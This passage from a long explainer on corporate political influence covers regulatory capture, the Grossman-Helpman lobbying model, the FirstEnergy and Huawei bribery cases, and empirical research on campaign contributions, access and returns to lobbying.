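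People also move from industry into government. In *Redefining Air*, Senators Carper and Whitehouse (2019) describe how two lawyers from Hunton, a firm that represented industry groups, took posts at the EPA's air office, and they say the firm's clients then got the policies they wanted. Both senators were Democrats criticising a Republican administration, and their account leaves open whether the lawyers changed policy or were appointed because the administration already wanted those policies.

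A former industry lawyer may also sincerely share the industry's views. Engstrom (2013) distinguishes classic capture, which rests on unequal stakes and unequal ability to organise, from "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry. Laws against bribery can't do much about cognitive capture, because the official has taken no bribe and thinks she is right.

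### What the government charges for a favour

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 1994, put the contest between companies and the public into one expression. They studied trade policy, but the idea applies to other favours. The government chooses the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

G = C + aW

C is the total interest groups contribute. W is public welfare in dollars, added up over everyone, including the companies' owners. The weight a is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Each organised group tells the government how much it would give for each possible policy, and people who belong to no group offer nothing.

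In the solvent ban example, the company gains $100 million and the public loses $100 million, so *W* stays the same. If the customers are not organised, the government will grant the ban for almost any contribution, however large *a* is.

Most favours also waste something. Suppose the ban costs each person $1.20, because some people stop buying paint they would have liked. The public now loses $120 million, and W falls by $20 million. The government will want at least $20 million times a to make up for it. If a is 1, the company can buy the ban for $20 million. If a is more than 5, the price is higher than the $100 million the company would gain, so the company gives up.

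Goldberg and Maggi (1999) tested the model on American import barriers in 1983, in an article also called *Protection for Sale*, and found that the pattern of barriers broadly fitted. They estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* about 49. At that weight, the wasteful version of the ban would cost the company $980 million, so the ban would fail.

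Even so, the company could get the ban as long as it wasted no more than about $2 million, meaning it cost each person $1.02 or less. A government like this protects the public well against waste but very badly against policies that simply transfer the public's money to companies. The estimate is also indirect, because Goldberg and Maggi inferred the weight from which industries got protection. The model makes no simple prediction about how much lobbies would pay the government.

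Song (2008), in a later paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that real lobbies do not offer a schedule of payments for every possible policy, and that the model leaves out the legislature. Openly offering such a schedule would be bribery, so the model makes more sense as a description of what politicians and donors come to expect of each other without saying so.

### Can democracy correct itself?

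If every citizen belonged to some organised group, the offers in Grossman and Helpman's model would balance out and the government would choose free trade. The economist Gary Becker argued more broadly in 1983 that pressure groups compete, and that the more a favour wastes, the more reason its victims have to fight it. If the solvent ban cost the public $300 million to give the company $100 million, the losers would have three times as much at stake. Paint manufacturers, who buy solvent by the tonne, might well lead the opposition.

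Becker's argument works best where some of the losers are large companies. It is much less reassuring where the losses fall only on scattered households, because the outcome depends on how well each side can organise. The argument also implies that governments will tend to choose the least wasteful way of doing a favour. However, Grossman and Helpman found that interest groups may sometimes prefer trade barriers to more efficient ways of getting the same money, which fits Stigler's point about subsidies.

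Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that political markets are about as efficient as economic ones. Politicians compete for office, so a challenger can win votes by exposing an incumbent's favours. Voters don't have to study each issue, because they can rely on political parties' reputations and discount claims from people with a stake in the outcome. Voters' mistakes may also cancel out if as many people err in one direction as in the other.

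This argument is stronger than it may look. No challenger will win an election over one favour that costs each voter a dollar, but a thousand favours like the solvent ban would cost each voter $1,000, which is enough to campaign on. The deregulation of airlines and trucking suggests that reformers can sometimes win such fights. Still, the challenger has to find the favours and explain them, probably while raising money from some of the companies that benefit. Voters can discount an advertisement only if they know who paid for it, and dark money hides this. And voters' mistakes don't cancel out when everyone has seen the same misleading advertisement.

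The political scientist Pepper Culpepper takes a position between Wittman's and Stigler's. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the closing chapter of a book on corporate takeovers and executive pay, he concludes that business loses influence over an issue as the public cares more about it. On issues the public cares little about, managers rely on lobbying and on legislators' deference to their expertise. Culpepper thinks these matter more than campaign donations.

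Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) describes a Dutch committee on takeover rules that managers dominated. The committee left companies' defences against hostile takeovers in place, which was what the managers wanted most, so it succeeded for them even though it might look like a failure.

Business can lose when an issue draws public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) notes that Swiss business was united on immigration and executive pay but lost popular votes on both. Attention did not hurt business in a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax, however. Business associations persuaded the press to describe the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized companies, and public opinion turned against it.

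Salience therefore protects the public mainly when people can tell which side they are on. Voters can also follow only a few issues at a time, and the chemical maker's best hope is that the solvent ban never becomes one of them. Journalists can bring the ban to voters' attention, and Culpepper regards the media as the main way democracies correct themselves. He worries that this works less well when supporters of different parties no longer read about the same events, because a scandal that only half the voters have heard of may not frighten anyone in office.

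## How have companies bribed legislators in practice?

Most of what outsiders know about corporate bribery comes from criminal cases, because investigators can seize bank records and record conversations, which journalists and voters usually can't. In Ohio, the electricity company FirstEnergy paid about $60 million to make an ally speaker of the state's House of Representatives and get a bailout of two nuclear plants passed. The company admitted its part, and a jury convicted the speaker. Belgian prosecutors suspect that lobbyists for Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, paid members of the European Parliament to sign a letter, but they had not proved this in court by June 2026.

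### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

In 2017 FirstEnergy wanted the state to subsidise two loss-making nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. Larry Householder, a Republican who had been speaker in the early 2000s, had just returned to the House and wanted to be speaker again. The speaker largely decides which bills come to a vote.

An adviser to Householder set up Generation Now, a nonprofit that did not have to name its donors. FirstEnergy began by paying it $250,000 a quarter and later paid far more, some of it through a second nonprofit that the company controlled. Householder's team spent the money on the 2018 campaigns of candidates who would support him, and the House elected him speaker in January 2019.

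That April, his allies introduced House Bill 6, which added a charge to electricity bills across the state to pay for the plants. The House passed the final version in July by 51 votes to 38, one more than the 50 it needed. Opponents then began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal the law. Generation Now paid for advertisements against the repeal and hired people to obstruct the signature collection. A lobbyist on Householder's side, Matt Borges, gave $15,000 to a worker on the repeal campaign in exchange for inside information. The campaign missed its deadline.

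Much of this spending would have been legal on its own. It became bribery because Householder had agreed to deliver the bailout in return. He also spent roughly half a million dollars of the money on himself, including on repairs to a house in Florida.

A federal jury convicted Householder and Borges of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025. Borges received five years in prison. Householder received 20 years and was still serving his sentence in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). Two other members of the group were cooperating with prosecutors while awaiting sentencing, and another died by suicide after pleading not guilty.

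FirstEnergy settled with federal prosecutors in 2021. It admitted conspiring to pay officials for official acts and using nonprofits to hide the payments, and it paid a $230 million penalty. In return, the prosecutors agreed to drop their charge after three years if the company cooperated.

The company paid for a leader, who helped choose the members and then controlled what they voted on. In models of committee bribery, by contrast, buyers bargain with members one vote at a time. Many of the 51 members who voted yes may have known nothing of the deal, and some had their own reasons to save the plants, such as jobs in their districts.

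### The payment to Sam Randazzo

FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor appointed him to run the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulates the company. In its settlement, FirstEnergy admitted that it had paid him to use that office in its favour, including by helping with House Bill 6. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges and died by suicide before trial.

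State prosecutors charged Charles Jones, the company's former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its former chief lobbyist, with arranging the payment. The company had fired both men, and both pleaded not guilty. Their trial in Akron lasted six weeks, and the jury deliberated for nine days. On March 31, 2026, the jurors told the judge that they could not agree, and the trial ended without a verdict (Brown, 2026, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*).

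One difficulty was whether Randazzo was a public official when he received the money. Jon Husted, a former lieutenant governor of Ohio, testified that at the time Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to get the job. If so, it is harder to argue that they were paying Randazzo for what he would do in that job.

In early June 2026 a grand jury indicted both men again on a combined 22 counts, including bribery. According to ABC News, Ohio's attorney general said investigators had new information, while the defence was asking the judge to acquit both men on the evidence from the first trial. Federal prosecutors had already charged them in a separate case in January 2025. The company's confession does not settle any of these charges, because a company can admit to a crime without establishing which employees committed it.

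### What FirstEnergy paid for each dollar

ABC News values the bailout at $1 billion, while Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* puts it at $1.3 billion. The company and its subsidiary paid $64.3 million in total (the $60 million plus the $4.3 million), so the bailout was worth roughly 16 to 20 times what they paid.

The company never collected that return, because the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, after the arrests and before customers had paid any of it. But the company still expected to receive the money when it made its payments, so the ratio helps explain why it took the risk.

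Fines reduce the profit from bribery less than one might expect. FirstEnergy paid $230 million to federal prosecutors and another $120 million in later settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission and the state of Ohio. Including the bribes, it spent about $414 million, or 41 cents for each dollar of a $1 billion bailout. If the bailout had survived, the company would have made a large profit even after the fines. This estimate excludes its legal fees, a shareholder lawsuit, the fall in its share price and the risk of prison for its executives.

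### Huawei and the 5G letter

By late 2020 several European governments were restricting Huawei's equipment in their 5G mobile networks because they feared China could use it for spying. In February 2021 eight MEPs wrote to three members of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Without naming Huawei, the letter urged them not to ban foreign 5G equipment on national security grounds.

Belgian prosecutors allege that Huawei's lobbyists paid for the 5G letter that eight members of the European Parliament (MEPs) signed. The lobbyists allegedly offered €15,000 to the letter's author and €1,500 to each of the other seven signatories, according to Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament shields MEPs from Huawei corruption probe*. That would total €25,500. Press accounts of the court file describe invoices for about €46,000 of consultancy and campaign work, which investigators think disguised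 the payments. Five of the signatories denied receiving any money, as Genovese (2025) reported in *MEPs who signed Huawei-linked 5G letter deny payments*. Huawei responded to the first reports by repeating that it has "zero tolerance" for corruption, according to Belga's *Huawei reiterates 'zero tolerance' for corruption amid EU bribery allegations*.

The most prominent suspect in Parliament is Fulvio Martusciello, an Italian conservative who was the first to sign the letter. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Fulvio Martusciello* (2026) sets out allegations that he was the main supporter of drafting it and received disguised payments. Around the same time, he proposed amendments to a resolution on competition policy that appear to have served Huawei's interests. Martusciello denies wrongdoing. "I have never received either promises or pressure to sign the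 letter," he told Euronews (Genovese, 2026, *European Parliament lifts immunity of Italian MEP embroiled in Huawei corruption scandal*).

Police searched Huawei's Brussels offices in March 2025, and prosecutors soon charged five people, four of them with active corruption and membership of a criminal organisation, according to Reuters' *Five charged in European Parliament Huawei bribery probe*. By March 2026 the number of people charged had risen to eight, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian judiciary criticised over MEP being wrongly named in Huawei case*. MEPs have immunity from legal proceedings in countries other than their own while Parliament is in session, so in May 2025 Belgian authorities asked Parliament to lift the immunity of five members.

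They withdrew one request almost immediately because Giusi Princi had not been an MEP when the alleged conduct took place. Parliament voted on the other four on June 16, 2026, more than a year later. It lifted Martusciello's immunity by 344 votes to 234, with 25 abstentions, but did not lift the immunity of Daniel Attard, Salvatore De Meo or Nikola Minchev. A committee had recommended lifting Martusciello's immunity on June 3, although some reports after that vote wrongly said that Parliament had protected four members.

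The evidence against the other three was much weaker. Attard had watched a football match from a stadium box that Huawei rented for €45,000 a season, and prosecutors did not know what his attendance had cost. They later made further allegations against him, then admitted in March 2026 that they had confused him with someone else, according to the European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Daniel Attard* (2026). MaltaToday's *European Parliament upholds Daniel Attard's immunity effectively shutting down Huawei bribery probe* reports that the bank transactions they had flagged belonged to a village mayor with the same name.

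Minchev had also been in the box and had attended a dinner with a Huawei executive, according to the European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Nikola Minchev* (2026). The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Salvatore De Meo* (2026) describes a dinner, an alleged gift, a promotional video in which De Meo praised Huawei's technology, and a claim that the company had invested in his constituency in exchange for his public support. Parliament still found too few concrete facts in the request.

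In Freund (2026), *Huawei Scandal*, Daniel Freund, an MEP who campaigns against corruption, accused Parliament of trying to block the prosecutors' work. Having MEPs decide whether police may investigate their colleagues is awkward, particularly by secret ballot, because voters cannot learn who protected whom. But after the mistakes about Princi and Attard, Parliament had good reason to ask for more evidence. Martusciello has not been found guilty of anything, and the three who kept their immunity have not been acquitted.

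### Hiding the payments

Both cases involve intermediaries between the company and the politician. FirstEnergy used nonprofits, and Huawei's lobbyists allegedly used contractors who billed for consultancy. The OECD examined 427 concluded cases of foreign bribery for its 2014 *Foreign Bribery Report* and found that three out of four involved an intermediary.

Paying through an intermediary makes the payment harder to connect to the favour. It also gives the company an innocent explanation, since companies legitimately donate to nonprofits and hire consultants. Giving someone a seat in a football stadium box allows a similar explanation, because companies routinely entertain people there. Investigators who find the payment still have to show that it was made in exchange for the favour.

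A bribery scheme is also easier to keep secret if few people know about it. Federal prosecutors charged Householder, four associates and Generation Now, although many more people worked on the campaigns that the money paid for. Someone who prints a candidate's leaflets doesn't need to know why a power company is paying for them.

### How investigators found out

Even a small group has to approach outsiders, and some of them go to the police. Borges paid a worker on the Ohio repeal campaign, but the worker reported the offer to the FBI and recorded their conversations. Agents also tapped a lobbyist's phone, obtained bank records and read messages between the participants. Jurors could therefore learn what people had said about the arrangement, and prosecutors did not have to infer a bargain from a donation and a vote.

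The Huawei investigation reportedly began with a tip from Belgian intelligence, according to OCCRP's *Belgian-Led Raids Target Huawei Bribery Scheme in EU Parliament*. MaltaToday's *Anderlecht corporate box at centre of Huawei corruption probe bugged* cites a Politico report that police then bugged the stadium box.

The EU's anti-fraud office had received an earlier tip in 2022 but did not open an inquiry, and its director said the tip lacked concrete details, according to The European Conservative's *EU's Anti-Fraud Office Will Not Investigate 'Huaweigate'*. Parliamentary staff might have supplied such details, but they have reason to stay quiet. The European Policy Centre's *How not to fix a corruption problem* notes that the staff members in all three whistleblowing cases reported in the Parliament in 2016 lost their jobs. It also cites a survey in which two-thirds of staff said they would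 hesitate to report wrongdoing to their superiors.

In the OECD's sample, about a third of cases came to light because a company or individual involved confessed to the authorities. Only about one in fifty came directly from a whistleblower, although some companies had learned of the bribes from their own employees before confessing. These figures cover only bribes that were discovered. A bribe may never appear in any statistics if everyone involved is happy with it and it leaves no odd payment for an auditor to question.

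### Why prosecutions fail

Householder argued that he had accepted ordinary political support from a company whose plants he wanted to save anyway. This would often be a good defence, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a helpful vote is weak evidence of bribery. Prosecutors need evidence of the bargain itself, which they may never get without recordings or a cooperating participant.

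Prosecutors also have to prove that the conduct meets the exact terms of the law. The jury in Jones and Dowling's trial had to consider whether a man about to become an official already counted as one. Defendants can raise similar defenses under Supreme Court rulings if the payment was made in return for an introduction (*McDonnell*) or offered only after the official had acted (*Snyder*).

Small gifts cause a different problem because they can be anything from a bribe to an ordinary courtesy. The prosecutors in Brussels could show that a politician had watched football with a Huawei representative, but they could not say what the ticket was worth, and to prove it was a bribe they had to connect it to a decision the politician made.

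Legislators also have special protections. European law bars proceedings over an MEP's votes or opinions, though Parliament decided that the allegations against Martusciello did not concern these. In the United States, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause stops federal prosecutors from using a member of Congress's votes and speeches as evidence against her. They can still prosecute her for promising to sell a vote, but they must prove it without showing the jury how she voted. These rules exist to stop governments from using bribery charges to punish their opponents in the legislature.

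Delays can also hurt prosecutions. The executives accused of arranging the payment to Randazzo went on trial seven years after it was made, and by then he was dead. Presidents can also end a federal case with a pardon. In December 2025, President Donald Trump pardoned Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who was awaiting trial. Prosecutors had accused Cuellar of taking about $600,000 from an Azerbaijani state oil company and a Mexican bank. Cuellar denied the accusation.

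### American enforcement against foreign bribery since 2025

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, also covers foreign companies listed in the United States. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to review its existing cases under the Act and to open no new investigations for 180 days unless the attorney general approved an exception. He argued that prosecutors had stretched the law and disadvantaged American companies against foreign competitors.

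An American company may well lose a contract to a rival that pays bribes. But the law helps companies refuse to pay, because an executive can tell an official who demands a bribe that she could go to prison for paying it. If the United States stops enforcing the law, other countries have less reason to enforce their own laws and risk their companies' contracts.

The department issued new guidelines in June 2025 and resumed opening cases. A senior official must now approve each new investigation. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should prioritise bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or harms identifiable American companies, and should not pursue routine business courtesies.

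In April 2025, while the pause was in force, prosecutors dropped charges against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company. The two, who denied the charges, were about to stand trial over an alleged bribe of about $2 million for a building permit in India. The department was tougher on Tigo Guatemala, a telecoms company that agreed in November 2025 to pay $118 million. The company admitted bribing members of Guatemala's Congress, many of them every month, to support laws that benefited it. Some of the cash had come from drug trafficking, so the case fitted the new priorities.

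Tigo paid many legislators, while FirstEnergy relied mainly on one leader, so Tigo's scheme is closer to the vote-buying described in economic theory. But Tigo paid the legislators regularly, in cash, and did not get their votes for a trivial sum.

Congress has not repealed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges. A company that bribes a foreign legislator in 2026 could still face prosecution in 2031, under a different president. It might also face prosecution in other countries. In March 2025, a month after Trump's order, Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force on international bribery.

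## How much policy does corporate money buy?

FirstEnergy's bailout was worth 16 to 20 times what the company paid in bribes. Legal influence can look like it brings an even higher return. In 1985 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 to keep a subsidy for sugar producers. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a yes vote, and that without the industry's money the subsidy would have lost 203 to 210. At $3,000 each, the 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000, and the subsidy brought the industry more than $5 billion over five years.

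In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions worth hundreds of billions were at stake. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) discusses this puzzle, known as the Tullock paradox. By 2000 campaigns cost $3 billion, but federal spending had reached $2 trillion.

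In a normal market, returns like the sugar industry's would attract more money until the returns fell. Yet in 2000, about 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

Political contributions seem surprisingly small partly because they are compared with the wrong numbers. US defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in 2000, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts, but most of that paid for making the goods. The relevant comparison is with the extra profit that came from political favour. Contributions are also a small part of what companies spend to influence policy. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions.

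The sugar estimate is also hard to believe as it stands. If $3,000 bought a vote, the four more votes needed to save the subsidy would have cost $12,000, and companies that use sugar could have bought them back for about the same amount.

### Why might companies spend so little?

Ansolabehere and colleagues think that companies give little to politics because they get little in return. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that campaigns and parties raised for the 2000 elections. Some 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each, and hardly anyone expects a subsidy for that amount. The researchers therefore see most giving as a form of participation, like donating to a charity or a public radio station. Even top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics. In races for state governor, campaign spending rose with people's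 incomes. If donors were buying a share of the state's budget, spending should also have risen with the size of that budget, but it did not once the researchers accounted for income. A politician who can raise money from so many people has less need to sell policy to the few who want something in return.

These figures predate *Citizens United*, and a politician who once needed thousands of small donors may now worry about a single very large one. After the 2012 election, however, the political scientist Raymond La Raja wrote in Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* that most corporations had avoided super PACs because bad press could hurt them more than the spending would help. AI companies and their investors have been less cautious in the 2026 elections.

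Another explanation is that competition between politicians keeps the price of favours low. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* points out that more than one coalition of legislators can usually pass a given favour, so a coalition that asks too much will be undercut by another. Pivotal bribes could push the price down further. But low prices don't explain why companies buy so few favours, since people usually buy more of something when it is cheap.

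Companies may hold back because they can't be sure of getting what they pay for. If the chemical maker gives to a senator who then votes to keep the groundwater clause, it cannot sue her for a refund, and making the gift conditional on her vote would have been a crime. Even a senator who wants to help may fail, because the favour also has to get through the other chamber and past the president. La Raja argues that this makes new policies expensive to buy and existing ones much cheaper to defend. If a contribution has a one in a thousand chance of securing a $100 million favour, it is worth at most $100,000, which makes the paradox much less puzzling.

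A company may also get its way without spending anything if senators know it has $5 million ready to use against them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) compares researchers who count only the money spent to police who judge how much guns matter in robberies by counting only the guns that are fired.

Low spending could therefore mean that companies have little influence, or that they get a lot of it for little money. To find out which, researchers have to look at what officials do.

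### Why is it hard to measure what money does?

Companies tend to give to their allies, so a researcher who compares senators who took a chemical maker's money with senators who didn't may overestimate how many votes against a groundwater clause the money bought.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the company gives only to undecided senators, and the money persuades half of them to oppose the clause. As a group, they will still oppose it less often than the company's firm allies, who received nothing because they didn't need persuading. The money will then seem to have backfired, even though it worked. Companies may also pay after a vote, as a reward, which makes it hard to tell whether the money or the vote caused the other.

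Spending by opponents also hides the effects of the company's spending. If an environmental group spends as much as the company, the clause may have the same chance as if neither had spent anything, even though either side would have hurt its chances by stopping first. And the company's greatest success might leave no record, as when a committee never writes the clause because it expects a fight.

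Most researchers have looked at how legislators vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 such studies and found that in about three out of four cases, PAC contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's side. They also ran their own test, using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for how often House members vote with the business lobby. In a simple comparison covering 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores at other times, which removes the influence of settled beliefs, the effect of money disappeared.

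This is good evidence that contributions seldom change votes on major business bills, but weaker evidence about everything else, because the Chamber scores only 12 to 20 bills in each two-year Congress and most proposals never reach a vote. The scores would also miss the kind of influence that Hall and Deardorff described, where a lobbyist helps a friendly legislator work harder on a cause without changing how she votes.

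### Do donors get more meetings?

An experiment can avoid the problem that companies choose whom to support. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, was asking members of the House to sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. Working with Kalla and Broockman, the group emailed 191 congressional offices and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. All of them had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only 64 randomly chosen offices. It described the members to the other 127 simply as constituents.

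| Who met the group | Offices told they were constituents | Offices told they were donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it made a meeting with the member or the chief of staff about five times as likely. Shared beliefs can't explain this, because the two groups had similar offices and similar donors. But the result rests on very few meetings. Eight of the 64 offices that were told about donations offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 that weren't. Kalla and Broockman calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

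The emails did not include how much anyone had given, or to whom. A company whose executives have supported a member for years would probably get a meeting at least as easily. But a meeting is only a chance to persuade someone. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices, and Congress never voted on it.

Officials do not always favour donors. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how cities in five states handled requests for public records and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Cities must by law answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

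### What is a connection worth?

Companies can also get access by hiring lobbyists who used to work for legislators. These lobbyists bring in more money than others, but that might be because they are talented or understand how Congress works. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates skill from connections by looking at how lobbyists' revenue changes when the senator they worked for leaves office. If the senator retires or loses an election, the lobbyist still knows as much about Congress but no longer has that connection in the Senate.

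Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent on average. The drop was immediate, and revenue did not recover. In a 2011 draft, they put the loss at about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The drop was large for lobbyists whose old boss had sat on the Senate's Finance or Appropriations committees, which deal with taxes and spending, or on the House's tax committee, Ways and Means. Lobbyists whose old bosses had sat on none of these committees had no detectable drop in revenue.

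Clients therefore pay for access itself, and they pay most for access to the people who write tax and spending provisions. This doesn't prove that they get better policy in return, but companies that hire lobbyists year after year have had many chances to notice if the connections are useless.

Public records miss some of these connections, because people who spend only a small part of their time lobbying do not have to register. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) examines former congressional officials who join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. In a 2020 draft, d'Este and colleagues found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when such people joined.

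### What return does lobbying earn?

In 2004 Congress gave American multinationals a tax holiday that let them bring home foreign profits for a limited time and pay at most 5.25 percent in tax instead of 35 percent. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that companies that had lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

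The press repeated this figure widely, but it was calculated as if lobbying had produced the entire tax saving. Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the same low rate, and Congress might well have passed the holiday even if Eli Lilly had spent nothing. The lobbying also came at an unusually good time. Congress was about to save some $50 billion by repealing an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, and companies were competing to suggest uses for the money. Stephen Mazza, one of the three researchers, told the Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether such a return was normal.

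Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, asked what an additional dollar of lobbying had bought. Companies with more profits abroad had more reason to lobby and also more tax to save, so simply comparing companies that lobbied more with those that lobbied less would exaggerate the effect. They therefore looked for something that would change how much a company lobbied without directly changing how much money it brought home, and chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most from the company's PAC. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally could spend less on lobbying for a tax cut, because the ally already favoured one.

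With this method, an extra dollar of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings for the typical company, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. This estimate could be well off if companies with conservative allies also tended to have more or less money abroad for other reasons. Chen and colleagues expect it to be on the high side because it leaves out what companies had spent on lobbying in earlier years.

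Both estimates also come from a campaign that succeeded, so they probably overstate the typical return on lobbying. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, included the failures. Kang identified 538 proposed changes to federal energy policy in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, and used software to follow each one from bill to bill, because a proposal that fails in one bill can pass in another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Only 45 of the 538 proposals were enacted.

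Kang then built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend on each proposal. Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, partly because rival coalitions cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects. Yet the coalitions' average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent.

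Lobbying that barely changes a proposal's chances can still be profitable because policies are worth so much. In Kang's estimates, a coalition with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change a proposal's chances by 1.2 percentage points. If the proposal is worth $500 million to the coalition, that change is worth $6 million, twice its cost. For the solvent ban, which is worth $100 million to the chemical maker, the same change would be worth only $1.2 million, so the company would lose money. At that rate, a favour has to be worth at least $250 million to justify spending $3 million on it. This may explain a good part of the Tullock paradox, since few companies want anything that valuable from the government, and those that do still fail most of the time.

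The weak point in Kang's estimate is that companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not what they spend on each proposal. Kang worked out the split by assuming that companies keep spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If companies often waste money on lobbyists, the true returns are lower than Kang estimated. Kang also left environmental groups out of the lobbying contest. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) warned that banning lobbying might still change policy considerably, because lobbying may affect which proposals Congress considers.

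### Whose side usually wins?

Some researchers have studied whether government policy tends to match what business wants, rather than looking at individual companies. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 national poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They estimated each proposal's support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

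Gilens and Page found that a US policy proposal had an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance was 16 percent when five interest groups were strongly against a proposal and none were in favour, and 47 percent when the groups were strongly in favour. Once they had allowed for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Several newspapers covering the study reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

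Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected that middle-income and affluent people agree too often for this method to tell their influence apart. Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which middle-income people had a little over half the influence of the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, it still estimated that they had essentially none. In the real data, the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 questions, and middle-income people got the outcome they wanted on 47 percent of those. Enns (2015) and Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) also stressed how often the two groups want the same thing.

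But winning 47 percent of disagreements doesn't prove that middle-income people have influence. They preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did, and most proposals fail regardless of who supports them.

The finding about interest groups is more relevant to corporate money. Bashir's main objection barely affects it, because the interest groups' positions had almost no correlation with those of either income group. Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because more business groups took part. Individually, a business group had about as much influence as a membership group. However, Gilens and Page counted organisations, not dollars, and some groups may have backed proposals that were going to pass anyway.

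For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors measured each side's resources on 98 issues, which they picked at random using interviews with lobbyists and followed for four years. Gilens and Page summarise the results as showing a modest advantage for the side with more money, lobbying and members. La Raja, citing the same book, says resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. The existing policy usually survived, so a company that wants to keep it has an advantage whatever its budget.

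### Which decisions can money influence most?

A company probably has its best chance with a narrow provision that few people notice. If the chemical maker wants an exemption from the groundwater rules for plants built before 1990, no voter is likely to ask about it, and the senator's party has no position on it. The high price of connections to the tax and spending committees fits this view. So does a study that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite, which found that lobbying brought universities more federal money if their area had a member on the House Appropriations Committee.

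Gilens and Page acknowledge that their data include few tax breaks or subsidies for just one or two companies, because pollsters don't ask about such things. The best-known study of who gets their way on policy therefore mostly leaves out the favours that companies could win most easily.

But money does not guarantee success even on obscure issues. Ansolabehere and colleagues also cite a study of trade cases, in which an industry asks officials to penalise cheap or subsidised imports. Few voters follow these cases, yet an industry's PAC contributions typically had no effect on its chances of winning. Most of the energy proposals that Kang followed were also obscure, and lobbying rarely decided what happened to them.

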